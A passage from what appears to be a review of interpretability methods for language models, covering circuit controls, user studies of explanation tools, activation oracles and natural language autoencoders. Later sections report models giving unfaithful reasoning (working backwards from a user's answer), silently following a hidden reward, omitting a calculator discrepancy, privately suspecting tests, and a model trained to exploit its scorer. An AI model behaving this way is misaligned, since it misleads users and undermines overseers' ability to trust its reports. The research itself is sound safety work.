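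These alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz noticed this pattern only after looking at some of the data. The measurements compare the scores of two possible answers, and Yavuz did not generate text to check whether each of the separate subsets produced the new answer.

Averaging over many prompts doesn't necessarily give a stable circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew new samples from the same prompts, reworded them and changed the search settings. In GPT-2 and two small Llama models, they often got very different circuits for the same task. Their methods rank whole components rather than transcoder features, so their figures don't apply directly to attribution graphs. A graph for one prompt avoids the sampling problem, but only because it doesn't describe how the model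 handles other prompts.

### Controls for a convincing picture

These experiments often compare selected neurons with random ones, but that comparison can miss an important failure. In another test by Yavuz, a small Qwen3 model chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 neurons also reduced this preference on new questions. These results alone don't show that they are the model's "capital" neurons.

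Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values from questions about other countries, and the answers hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same values every time. The model needed that constant signal, but there was no sign that it carried information about any particular capital. A user who wants to claim that a feature stands for Paris should therefore switch it off and also replace it with its value from a prompt about Stockholm.

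Méloux and colleagues recommend a broader set of controls in their paper on "dead salmons", the convincing results that a method can produce even when there is nothing to find. In one demonstration, they searched the activations of a BERT model with random weights for signs of whether film reviews were positive or negative. Some components correlated with the reviews' sentiment, and a probe could predict it better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes weak correlations like these, but it doesn't help when a result is well above chance and a random network does just as well.

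As with SAE features, the main control is a copy of the model with random weights. For an attribution graph, that would mean training a transcoder on the random copy and checking whether its graphs look as orderly as the real model's. Researchers can also reset only part of the model, rotate its activations at random, shuffle the labels or use a version from early in training. As few as twenty random comparisons can be enough to reach the usual 5% level of significance, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. When several explanations fit equally well, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them.

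Méloux and colleagues also respond to several objections. One is that better methods will solve these problems, but they point out that many of the improvements so far have been statistical controls described in other terms. Another is that a network does implement one particular algorithm. They reply that this may be true, but anyone who wants to find that algorithm still needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. A third, more practical objection is that an explanation only has to be useful for predicting or controlling the network. They largely agree, but a test of usefulness without a statistical control can also be misleading. If two different circuits correctly predict the effect of an intervention, they are equally good for a user who wants that prediction. They are no longer equally good if they predict different effects for the next intervention, which makes that intervention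 worth trying.

Méloux and colleagues do not apply their rules to exploration meant only to suggest hypotheses, or to studies of what people understand. But they cite research suggesting that people can mentally simulate only systems with a handful of interacting parts. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, the graph for a single acronym had 27 nodes even at the strictest pruning setting.

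## Do people who explore these displays understand the model better?

A reader can learn nothing from a graph even if it is perfectly faithful to the model, so only experiments with people can show whether it helps them understand. Three teams have run such experiments on their recent tools, but they measured different things. One gave beginners a quiz on how transformers work, another asked students questions about its displays, and the third collected ratings. None asked users to predict what the model would do on a new prompt, though other researchers had tested this a few years earlier with smaller models and simpler explanations.

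### Ninety beginners and seven questions

Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2 in a web browser and shows how data flows from the user's text to the next token. Users can open a step to see its arithmetic, and can adjust the temperature and other settings with sliders. More than 490,000 people have used it.

To test the tool, Cho and colleagues recruited people online who wanted to learn how text-generating AI works but said they knew little about it. They randomly assigned each person to the tool, a blog post about GPT-2 or a popular video series. They cut irrelevant parts from the blog post and videos so that all three covered the same ideas. Participants studied for up to 45 minutes, then answered seven multiple-choice questions without the material, such as why a transformer has several attention heads.

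People who had used the tool answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, or about five out of seven. The blog and video groups both scored lower, with a p-value of 0.021 for each comparison. If the tool were no better than the videos, an advantage this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The tests were one-sided, meaning they checked only for an advantage in the tool's favour. Two-sided tests, which allow for a difference in either direction, would roughly double the p-value to 0.042, still under the usual limit of 0.05.

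The exclusions are more worrying. Of 128 initial participants, the team removed 38 for failing an attention check, rushing the quiz or barely using the material. Studies with paid online volunteers usually need such a filter, but each group answered different attention questions, and people who lose interest in a video may differ from people who lose interest in an interactive diagram. The remaining 90, 30 per group, were therefore no longer a purely random split.

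The tool's advantage over the blog was clearest on the question about temperature and similar settings, which users of the tool could change. Scores were lower on the question about the MLP, the only topic without its own interactive elements. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that hands-on experiments help people learn, though MLPs may just be harder to understand.

Free exploration may not account for all of the benefit either. In an earlier test with 145 people, 74% preferred the tool to a blog post, but some didn't know what to look at first. The team then added a guided tour, which participants in the main study rated the most helpful feature. Because the study compared the whole tool with a blog post and videos, it can't separate the effect of exploring from the effect of good written instructions next to the picture.

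All seven questions, like those in the PatchLens quiz, are about language models in general, so a good score doesn't show that someone can predict which facts GPT-2 gets wrong or how it will continue a particular prompt. One participant described being able to map out the process as "the equivalent of a children's drawing of the solar system in crayon".

### A test that nearly everyone passed

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* describes a tool that goes further inside a model. ELIA has three pages about OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

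- a heat map of how much each token in the prompt influenced each token in the answer
- a PCA map that places the user's prompt among known kinds of task
- a graph of features from a cross-layer transcoder.

Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives each picture with some of the data behind it and writes an explanation for the user.

Eighteen computer-science undergraduates tried all three of ELIA's pages in about an hour. The paper describes its user study as limited to subjective ratings, but the students also answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. On average, novices got 95% right, students with some experience 98% and the most experienced students 100%. The paper concludes that ELIA reduced barriers to comprehension at every level of experience.

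These scores are too close to the maximum to support that conclusion. Novices averaged 95% on nine questions, less than half a question short of a perfect score, so experts had almost no room to do better. The paper also reports no significant correlation between experience and score (0.30, p = 0.23). But with only 18 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so experience may still matter a great deal.

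The study had no comparison group, so no one used the displays without Qwen's explanations, and it didn't test the students before they used ELIA. They may have learned from the explanations, or they may have already known enough computer science to pick the right answers. They also often relied on the facilitator for context, which a student at home couldn't do.

The students gave the PCA map a median rating of 5 out of 5 for clarity, and the heat map only 3 for ease of use. But a PCA map can look clear and still leave out most of the variation in the vectors, so its clarity rating is weak evidence that the students could draw correct conclusions from it.

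ELIA also checks Qwen's explanations automatically. It has Qwen list the factual claims in each explanation, then compares claims about numbers with the data behind the picture and sends more general claims back to Qwen to check whether they are plausible. Of 667 claims, 628 passed. The pass rate ranged from 86.8% for one kind of heat map to 100% for two kinds of explanation on the task-map page.

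What the paper calls faithfulness is an explanation's agreement with the display, not with the model's computation. According to one explanation, the token "of" helped the model to identify the context and answer "Paris". The program marked this claim as verified because the token's average influence score, 0.15, was above a threshold of 0.08, but nobody tested whether the token had that effect. According to another explanation, the early layers take apart the basic elements of the text. Qwen approved this as a "well-established general principle", which it could have done whatever the graph for OLMo-2 looked like.

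An explanation can also match a graph that is wrong. ELIA's transcoder has 512 features per layer, whereas the largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million in total. If the small transcoder imitates OLMo-2 badly, all of Qwen's claims could still pass the check. The designers also tested the graphs by removing the features and paths that ELIA had traced, which changed the probability of the output much more than removing random ones. So the traced features do affect the model's output, though this doesn't show that their labels are right.

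### Twelve people who liked a tool

The user study of ConceptViz, the search tool for SAE features, relied on ratings and interviews. Its 12 participants were computer-science students who had all taken part in research on language models and knew something about SAEs. After 20 minutes of training, they looked for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", then spent 20 minutes exploring a topic of their own, such as food or history.

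Finally, they rated their agreement with ten statements on a five-point scale. Average ratings ranged from 4.33 for "It is easy to learn the system" to 4.67 for wanting to use the system again and for how it supports the whole analysis. The statement that one view helped them understand what features mean averaged 4.42.

A student who had badly misunderstood a feature could have given ConceptViz the same ratings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's utility, meaning whether it helps people achieve a goal, from its plausibility. The ConceptViz ratings are closer to measuring plausibility. They also lack a baseline, since no one did the same tasks with another tool, such as the ordinary search on Neuronpedia. People who try out a new system for its designers may well rate it generously.

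The guided task could easily have included a test of utility. After choosing a feature, each student could have read 20 new sentences and predicted which would activate it. A program could then have run the sentences through the model and the SAE and counted the correct predictions. The test would have been worthwhile because even features with readable pages sometimes don't activate on new text that fits their examples.

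### Earlier tests of prediction

In 2020, Hase and Bansal had 32 students predict the outputs of two small neural networks, using the before-and-after test described at the start. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used facts about a person to predict whether their income was above $50,000. The students made more than 2,100 predictions.

Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation. The first, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around a single input and lists the words or facts with the most influence. The second gives a rule that usually leads to the same output, the third gives a series of edits that changes the output, and the fourth gives the most similar example from a stored set. The fifth combines the other four.

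For film reviews, students predicted 62.7% of the model's outputs correctly without explanations. The five explanation methods changed that accuracy by −1.9 to +3.8 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On the income task, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points. The method based on similar examples raised accuracy by 9.5 points in a separate test, in which students saw an input with its explanation and predicted the output for an edited version of that input.

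These were the only two significant results in 20 partly overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. But the margins of error for film reviews were around 10 points or more in each direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a method that added five points. The results give good reason to doubt that any of the explanations had a large effect on how well people could predict a model that reads text, though they don't prove that the explanations were useless.

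The students in Hase and Bansal's study couldn't try their own inputs, which is the main attraction of an interactive display. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues let participants do this in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), using models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task and the models nearly 90%, so participants couldn't predict the model well just by judging the reviews themselves.

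Participants first guessed the model's answer. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident or changed its answer, without changing what the review said about the stay. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but they couldn't invent a rude receptionist. The model's confidence updated as they typed. During training, some participants also saw coloured highlights on the words that mattered most, which updated too. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews. The table shows the results for the simpler of the two models, a linear one that adds up a weight for each word.

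| Linear model | No explanation | Word weights shown in training |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer guessed correctly | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Model's answer changed, in training | 8.2% | 36.7% |
| Model's answer changed, in the test | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Average drop in confidence, in the test | 5.9 points | 8.9 points |

While participants could see the weights, they changed the model's answer more than four times as often as people without them. Most of this advantage disappeared once the weights were gone, though these participants still reduced the model's confidence somewhat more than the others. Both groups' guesses were barely better than a coin toss. People can therefore use a display effectively without learning much from it.

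The second model was a version of BERT. Highlights from LIME and another popular method did not help participants reduce its confidence in the test. People clearly noticed highlights, since over 40% of edits across the study fell on highlighted words. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues also trained a linear model to imitate BERT, then showed participants the linear model's word weights and a list of its most important words. These participants became significantly better at lowering BERT's confidence, though not clearly better at guessing its answers.

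The useful information thus came from a second model. Unlike highlights on a single review, the word list applied to every review, which may be why people could use it on new ones. The participants had learned a rule of thumb that often worked on BERT, but this doesn't show that BERT itself adds up word weights. A user of a transcoder graph could likewise learn a rule that often predicts what the model does without describing how the model does it.

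Two other studies compared interactive explanations with static ones. Cheng and colleagues (2019) explained a decision-making algorithm to non-experts. The interactive version improved comprehension more but took people longer, according to a passage Wu quotes from the study in *Model Visualization*, a guest lecture for a Stanford course. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra time, since people tend to learn more from any material when they spend longer on it.

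In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) studied decisions people made with advice from a linear model. Online workers judged whether a defendant would break the terms of release or commit another crime, or guessed a person's profession from a short biography. In the interactive version, they could change the defendant's age or delete words from the biography and see how the model's prediction changed.

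Half of the cases were unlike the model's training data. For instance, one model was trained only on defendants aged 25 or over and then tested on younger ones. The model was less accurate on such cases, which gave people a better chance to catch its mistakes. Participants found the interactive explanations more useful than the static ones, but their decisions improved little. Liu, Lai and Tan warn that interaction may even reinforce people's biases. Someone who already suspects that age is decisive, for example, can spend the whole session moving the age slider.

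This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because a user may understand exactly how an algorithm weighs someone's age and still not know whether that person will reoffend. All four studies also used models that choose between a few answers. A language model can continue a text in countless ways, so it is probably harder to predict, and users probably have more to learn from explanations of it.

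### When the predictor is another language model

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so several papers from 2026 have a language model read the explanations and make the predictions instead. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used GPT-5-mini to predict the answers of three open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. GPT-5-mini read a passage, a question about it and the open model's answer, and then predicted that model's answer to a second question. It did this for 1,204 pairs of questions, both with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

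| Explanation of the first answer | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| The most influential word or phrase in the passage | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The most influential evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| A justification that the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

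These gains are much larger than people usually show. But Hong and Roth also had GPT-5-mini use one model's reasoning to make predictions about a different model. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for predictions about Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for predictions about the other two models, so about three quarters of the benefit had little to do with Llama in particular.

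One of their examples suggests where it came from. The model was asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and its reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. That reasoning helps with reading the passage, and it would be just as helpful for predicting how any other careful reader would answer.

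Poché and colleagues found a similar problem with classifiers: language models can often predict a classifier's outputs just by doing the task themselves. In one test, a classifier used biographies to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method described the classifier's concept of a dentist with words such as "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", and another with "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". The stand-in's average score was 0.712 with either method. Explicitly telling stand-ins to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse.

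Hiding the names of the answers, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0", keeps the stand-in from relying on what it knows about surgeons, but it also lets an explanation score well simply by giving the name away. Poché and colleagues tried an "explanation" that only revealed the names, and it beat every real method. They recommend including it as a control and using several language models as stand-ins. In their tests, three of the four stand-ins improved slightly with explanations, while Llama 3.1 8B got worse. Explanations helped most when the answers were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance, and the stand-in couldn't easily do the task itself.

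The choice of stand-in for a human reader can determine whether an explanation counts as good or bad. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour, using five stand-ins ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations helped the weak stand-ins and hurt the strong ones. Many of their confident, specific statements about what would change the model's answer were wrong. The results don't show which of the five stand-ins a human reader would resemble.

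Hong and Roth's January 2026 study compares people and language models more directly, by giving both similar tests. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker language model and about 15 for a stronger one, but by only 2 points for people. Some of this gap may exist because the language models could decline to guess and people couldn't. But on the questions that people answered, the language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

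Other fields have had trouble with artificial participants too. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) reports that language models can reproduce classic experiments on people, but with answers that are too accurate. Artificial participants also behave differently depending on the model used. When researchers had several models answer as economists and as ordinary people, only one model's economists were, as expected, less swayed by how a question was worded.

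A stand-in also skips much of what makes a display difficult for people. It has the whole explanation in its prompt, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to retain what they had learned until the test. It doesn't need to decide where to click, and it doesn't get tired halfway through a graph. These experiments can show that an explanation contains useful information, but not that a person would find or remember it.

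The papers behind the method largely accept this. *ConSim* (2025), which introduced the test that Poché and colleagues examined, states that such stand-ins do not replace studies with real people. It describes them as a cheap approximation that can show where a human study would be worth the money, and cites evidence that their conclusions tend to agree with those of human studies. Hong and Roth call it an open question how closely their results match human thinking.

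### Feeling sure

People often overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out step by step how the devices worked, the participants lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It is especially strong for devices with visible parts, because people mistake seeing the parts for knowing how they work together. A display of a language model makes thousands of hidden parts visible, so it could easily create the same illusion.

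In the Transformer Explainer study, people who watched the videos rated their understanding about as highly as people who used the tool, but did no better on the quiz than people who read the blog post. One video watcher gave a rating of 4 out of 5, then admitted during the quiz to not remembering the details.

Cho and colleagues suggest that interaction protects against this because users who change a setting immediately see whether they were right, but this only works if users make a prediction first. Someone who drags the temperature slider and watches the bars move may just think that the result makes sense, much as they would when watching a video. The tool could hide the new probabilities until the user has guessed which ones will rise.

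Professional experience doesn't reliably keep people from misreading a display. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use popular tools for explaining machine-learning models and surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The models in that study were far simpler than language models.

Seeing every part of a model doesn't help if there are too many parts. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed people models that estimate home prices. According to a summary by Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, people could predict the output of a linear model with two inputs but not one with eight, and they failed to correct the models' mistakes whichever model they saw. An attribution graph usually has many more than eight nodes, and its links are harder to interpret than the weights in a linear model.

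Written explanations can also create false confidence. In Hong and Roth's experiment with 28 people, confidence rose a lot, but participants made only about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If the predictions were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 18 predictions, so accuracy may not have really improved.

The participants' comments help explain this. They did well when an explanation stated a rule that the model also applied to the next question. But sometimes they abandoned a correct prediction because of a convincing detail that turned out to be irrelevant. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

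### Finding what you are looking for

Free browsing adds to this false confidence, because users choose which examples to look at and when to stop. Suppose a user thinks that a feature represents sarcasm, but it responds to half of all sentences at random. If the user writes down three sarcastic sentences in advance, the chance that all three activate the feature is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5%. If the user instead tries eight sentences and remembers the ones that work, the chance of finding at least three is 86%. Three matching examples are therefore much stronger evidence when the user chose those three sentences in advance.

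Researchers can make the same mistake. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues complain that many papers evaluate a method only by showing a few examples where the highlighted words match what the authors and readers expected. Wu warns that people who look at groups of neurons usually end up "forcing" meanings onto them. Users can guard against this by writing down their predictions before they look and counting failures as well as successes.

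A person who tries eight sentences and keeps three may still have found a good idea, but the search can't also serve as the test of that idea. In the ConceptViz demonstration, the sentence about a factory changed the user's idea of the "plant" feature, and tracing the two "green" features led Anthropic's researchers to their test with colour codes. In both cases the display gave them something to test that they might not have thought of otherwise.

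The experiment with hotel reviews supports researchers' use of displays to find ideas to test. Participants did far better at changing the linear model's answer while they could see the word weights, and researchers can keep a display open for as long as they need it. They can also check an idea on hundreds of new prompts, so a display that leads to nine wrong ideas and one right one can still be useful. The same display is more likely to harm a user who stops at the first plausible idea without checking it.

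The evidence that displays speed up research is mostly anecdotal so far. Many ConceptViz participants said they made unexpected discoveries about features, but the study did not check how many of these were true. A better experiment would give two groups of researchers the same model and the same amount of time, but let only one group use the display. Each group would write down its hypotheses, and the organisers would count how many hold on prompts that neither group had seen.

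## Would asking in words, or building a readable model, work better?

Someone who wants to know how a chat assistant reached an answer could skip the displays and ask it. The reply would be in plain language and address the user's own question, which no map or graph does. If users can't trust the reply, another option is to build the model so that the parts that compute the answer are readable from the start.

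### Haiku explains its arithmetic

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 described carrying the 1, but its attribution graph had separate paths for the approximate total and the last digit. If the estimate is from 88 to 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5, so the model doesn't need to carry.

Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but learned to add by whatever method gave the right next token. Nothing in training forced the explanation to match the method. A user who believed the explanation might expect Haiku to forget a carry now and then, as children do, even though Haiku doesn't use the method that leads to that error.

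Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more promising, because the model can use it, through attention, when producing the answer. GPT-5-mini predicted other models' answers much better after reading such reasoning. But the written steps can differ from the ones the model actually used. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, a user asks Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and mentions having got 4. Haiku writes that the cosine is 0.8, multiplies by 5 and confirms the 4. According to the attribution graph, Haiku got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer.

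A model can also leave out something that changed its answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. They then added to its hidden instructions a line of code that assigned a reward to even numbers. Opus almost always replied with an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward, so only comparing the two prompts revealed the reward's influence. Small changes to the prompt alter the effect, and it doesn't seem to occur through the public version of the model.

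### Putting questions to an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made such oracles from copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as whether the text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

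h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations from different layers arrive at the same strength.

The oracle learns from examples with known answers. Some are about hidden instructions. For example, if researchers have told an assistant to talk like a pirate, they know the right answer to a question about its tone. Others are yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a statement is true. In a third kind, the oracle receives activations from up to 20 tokens and predicts the tokens before or after them. The full set has about a million examples, and training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one graphics processor.

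An oracle can be right without revealing anything about the model. An activation contains traces of the text that produced it, so the oracle might reconstruct the text and answer from that, as any reader could. Researchers call this text inversion. To rule it out, Karvonen and colleagues asked about facts that appear nowhere in the text. They trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, ran the models on a prompt that contained only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as their favourite food. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%.

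In another test, versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for looking inside the model. Across four such tests, the oracles matched or beat the best rival method in three. The activations contain information that a reader of the text lacks, but a user who asked the oracle for the secret word would usually get a wrong one. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and were not trained to express doubt.

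*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the training questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that part. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's score on the paper's benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores 0. A separate score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

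The improved oracles still invent details often, so Bauer and colleagues recommend asking the same question several times. On a secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers accepted only words that appeared in at least eight of ten answers, 94.3% of the accepted words were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced one. At that rate, a user with 100 questions would get about 19 answers, about 18 of them correct.

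An oracle can also detect something that its answer doesn't show. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. In a test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), the original oracle's answers were right only half the time, no better than chance. But its score for "Yes" relative to "No" ranked a sycophantic case above an ordinary one 83% of the time. Bauer and colleagues add that a user can often learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning, so oracles are most useful when much of the computation isn't written out.

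### A description that has to rebuild the activation

Oracles need training examples whose answers researchers already know. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, don't. They consist of two language models: a *verbalizer*, which writes a short description of an activation, and a *reconstructor*, which sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

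‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the real activation, rescaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction. It has three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer and the reconstructor practise on these guesses.
2. The verbalizer writes descriptions of new activations, and the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each one.
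3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the same examples.

The measure of success is the share of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. It was around 0.3 to 0.4 after the first step and rose to 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the first step, some verbalizers wrote garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The readable style therefore comes largely from Opus 4.5, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that its guesses introduce unknown biases. They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French hardly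 affected the reconstructions, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Editing a description is a way to test it. When Opus 4.6 writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the description of its activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Opus's activation. "Mouse" and "house" then became the most common rhymes, though the change worked only about half the time and some results were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus.

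The rhyme test has a weakness, because the edit might only have made "mouse" more likely. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description for the odd-number prompt avoids this problem. It made Opus give odd numbers more often, even though neither word is a number. This is better evidence that the description had captured something Opus was using.

The descriptions nevertheless contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer wrote that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text doesn't name. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to determine whether a particular claim is true.

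All these error rates are for statements about the input text, which a user can check by reading it. A user can't check in the same way a statement that the model suspects something or plans to deceive someone, and nobody knows whether statements of that kind are false more or less often.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as a source of ideas to check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned a Russian speaker long before the reply began, so the team looked for faulty training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers. In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of 491. Opus used it but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph supported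 this.

The team also looked for signs that Opus suspected a test without saying so. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each reply and marked the reply if any description mentioned a test. They marked more than 5% of the replies in 10 of 16 sets of test prompts, and in seven of those 10 sets, Opus never voiced a suspicion. The figure for ordinary coding sessions was 4%, which came from two conversations about designing tests. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the figure. Sampling more tokens would raise the percentages, so they are useful only for comparison. They are still evidence that a model's written reasoning can leave out what it has noticed about its situation.

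A researcher or program without a precise question may do better with a verbalizer's descriptions than with an oracle. If someone asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the question suggests an answer. A verbalizer gets no such hint, so "Russian" in its description is stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by about ten points. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

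In another test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that its makers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. Agents with the descriptions could find this root cause of the model's odd behaviours without access to the training data, while features from sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found, and agents that could search the right part of the training data did well without them.

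Users can try the method on open models at Neuronpedia (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). Reading a whole conversation this way takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. The reinforcement-learning stage for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### A tutor or a library

People can also use conversation to operate other explanation tools. TalkToModel, which Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2023, let people ask about small prediction models, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of disease. A language model translated each question into commands, and conventional explanation programs carried them out. The answers therefore came from calculations on the prediction model, with the usual weaknesses of such methods. In a user study, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that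 they would use it over a point-and-click system, though this measures preference rather than understanding.

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the language model act as a teacher over many turns, estimating what the user knows and adapting its explanations to fit. If a user understood tokens but not attention, for instance, the model might choose an example that explains attention next. They hope that people could even learn concepts that no human has yet thought of from models.

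They concede that such conversations give up completeness and are poorly suited to high-stakes cases where the model may be deceptive. They are also hard to evaluate. The user's replies shape the explanation, so two users will receive different ones, and a good result may depend as much on the user as on the model. Unless the model has tools that examine its activations, it has no better grounds for describing its own computation than Haiku had for describing how it computed its sum.

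*Q&A or Document-Based?* (Cipriano, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared learning by asking with learning by browsing in a study of 16 blind and low-vision people who use screen readers. The material covered two invented worlds, each with 25 documents, and was unrelated to the internals of a model. Participants explored one world through linked pages and tactile diagrams, and the other by questioning a chatbot that had all the documents in its prompt. They then described each world from memory while a researcher drew a map of the concepts they mentioned.

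| | Documents | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Different documents visited, on average | 11.44 | 9.31 |
| Topics in the concept map, on average | 9.44 | 5.63 |
| Error rate in the concept map | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| People who learned more this way | 11 | 5 |
| People who thought they had learned more this way | 6 | 10 |

Participants picked up 67% more topics by browsing than by using a chatbot, with less than half the error rate. The researchers noticed no false answers from the chatbot, so the extra errors probably came from people misunderstanding or misremembering correct ones. Participants often didn't know what there was to ask about, whereas an index showed them. The chatbot was better for finding particular facts and combining information from different documents, and participants formed more densely connected concept maps with it.

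These results may not carry over to language models. The study used 25 documents that somebody had arranged into sensible topics. A model's features have no such arrangement, and a catalogue of 50 million of them has no index that a person could read. The study was also small, and Cipriano and colleagues suspect that sighted people might respond differently. Designers of chat-based explanations should worry most about how badly people judged their own learning. Nine participants felt more confident about applying what they had learned after using the chatbot, but only one participant did better with it.

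### Cutting 999 weights in every 1,000

A model with far fewer connections would leave less to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers of this kind on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually raising the share of zeros until the sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which favored storing each concept in one place.

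The team tested the models on 20 simple choices between two next tokens. For each one, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. These circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the model did depend on those parts.

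One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model chooses. The diagram therefore shows why the head attends to the opening mark, whereas an attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed and doesn't explain them.

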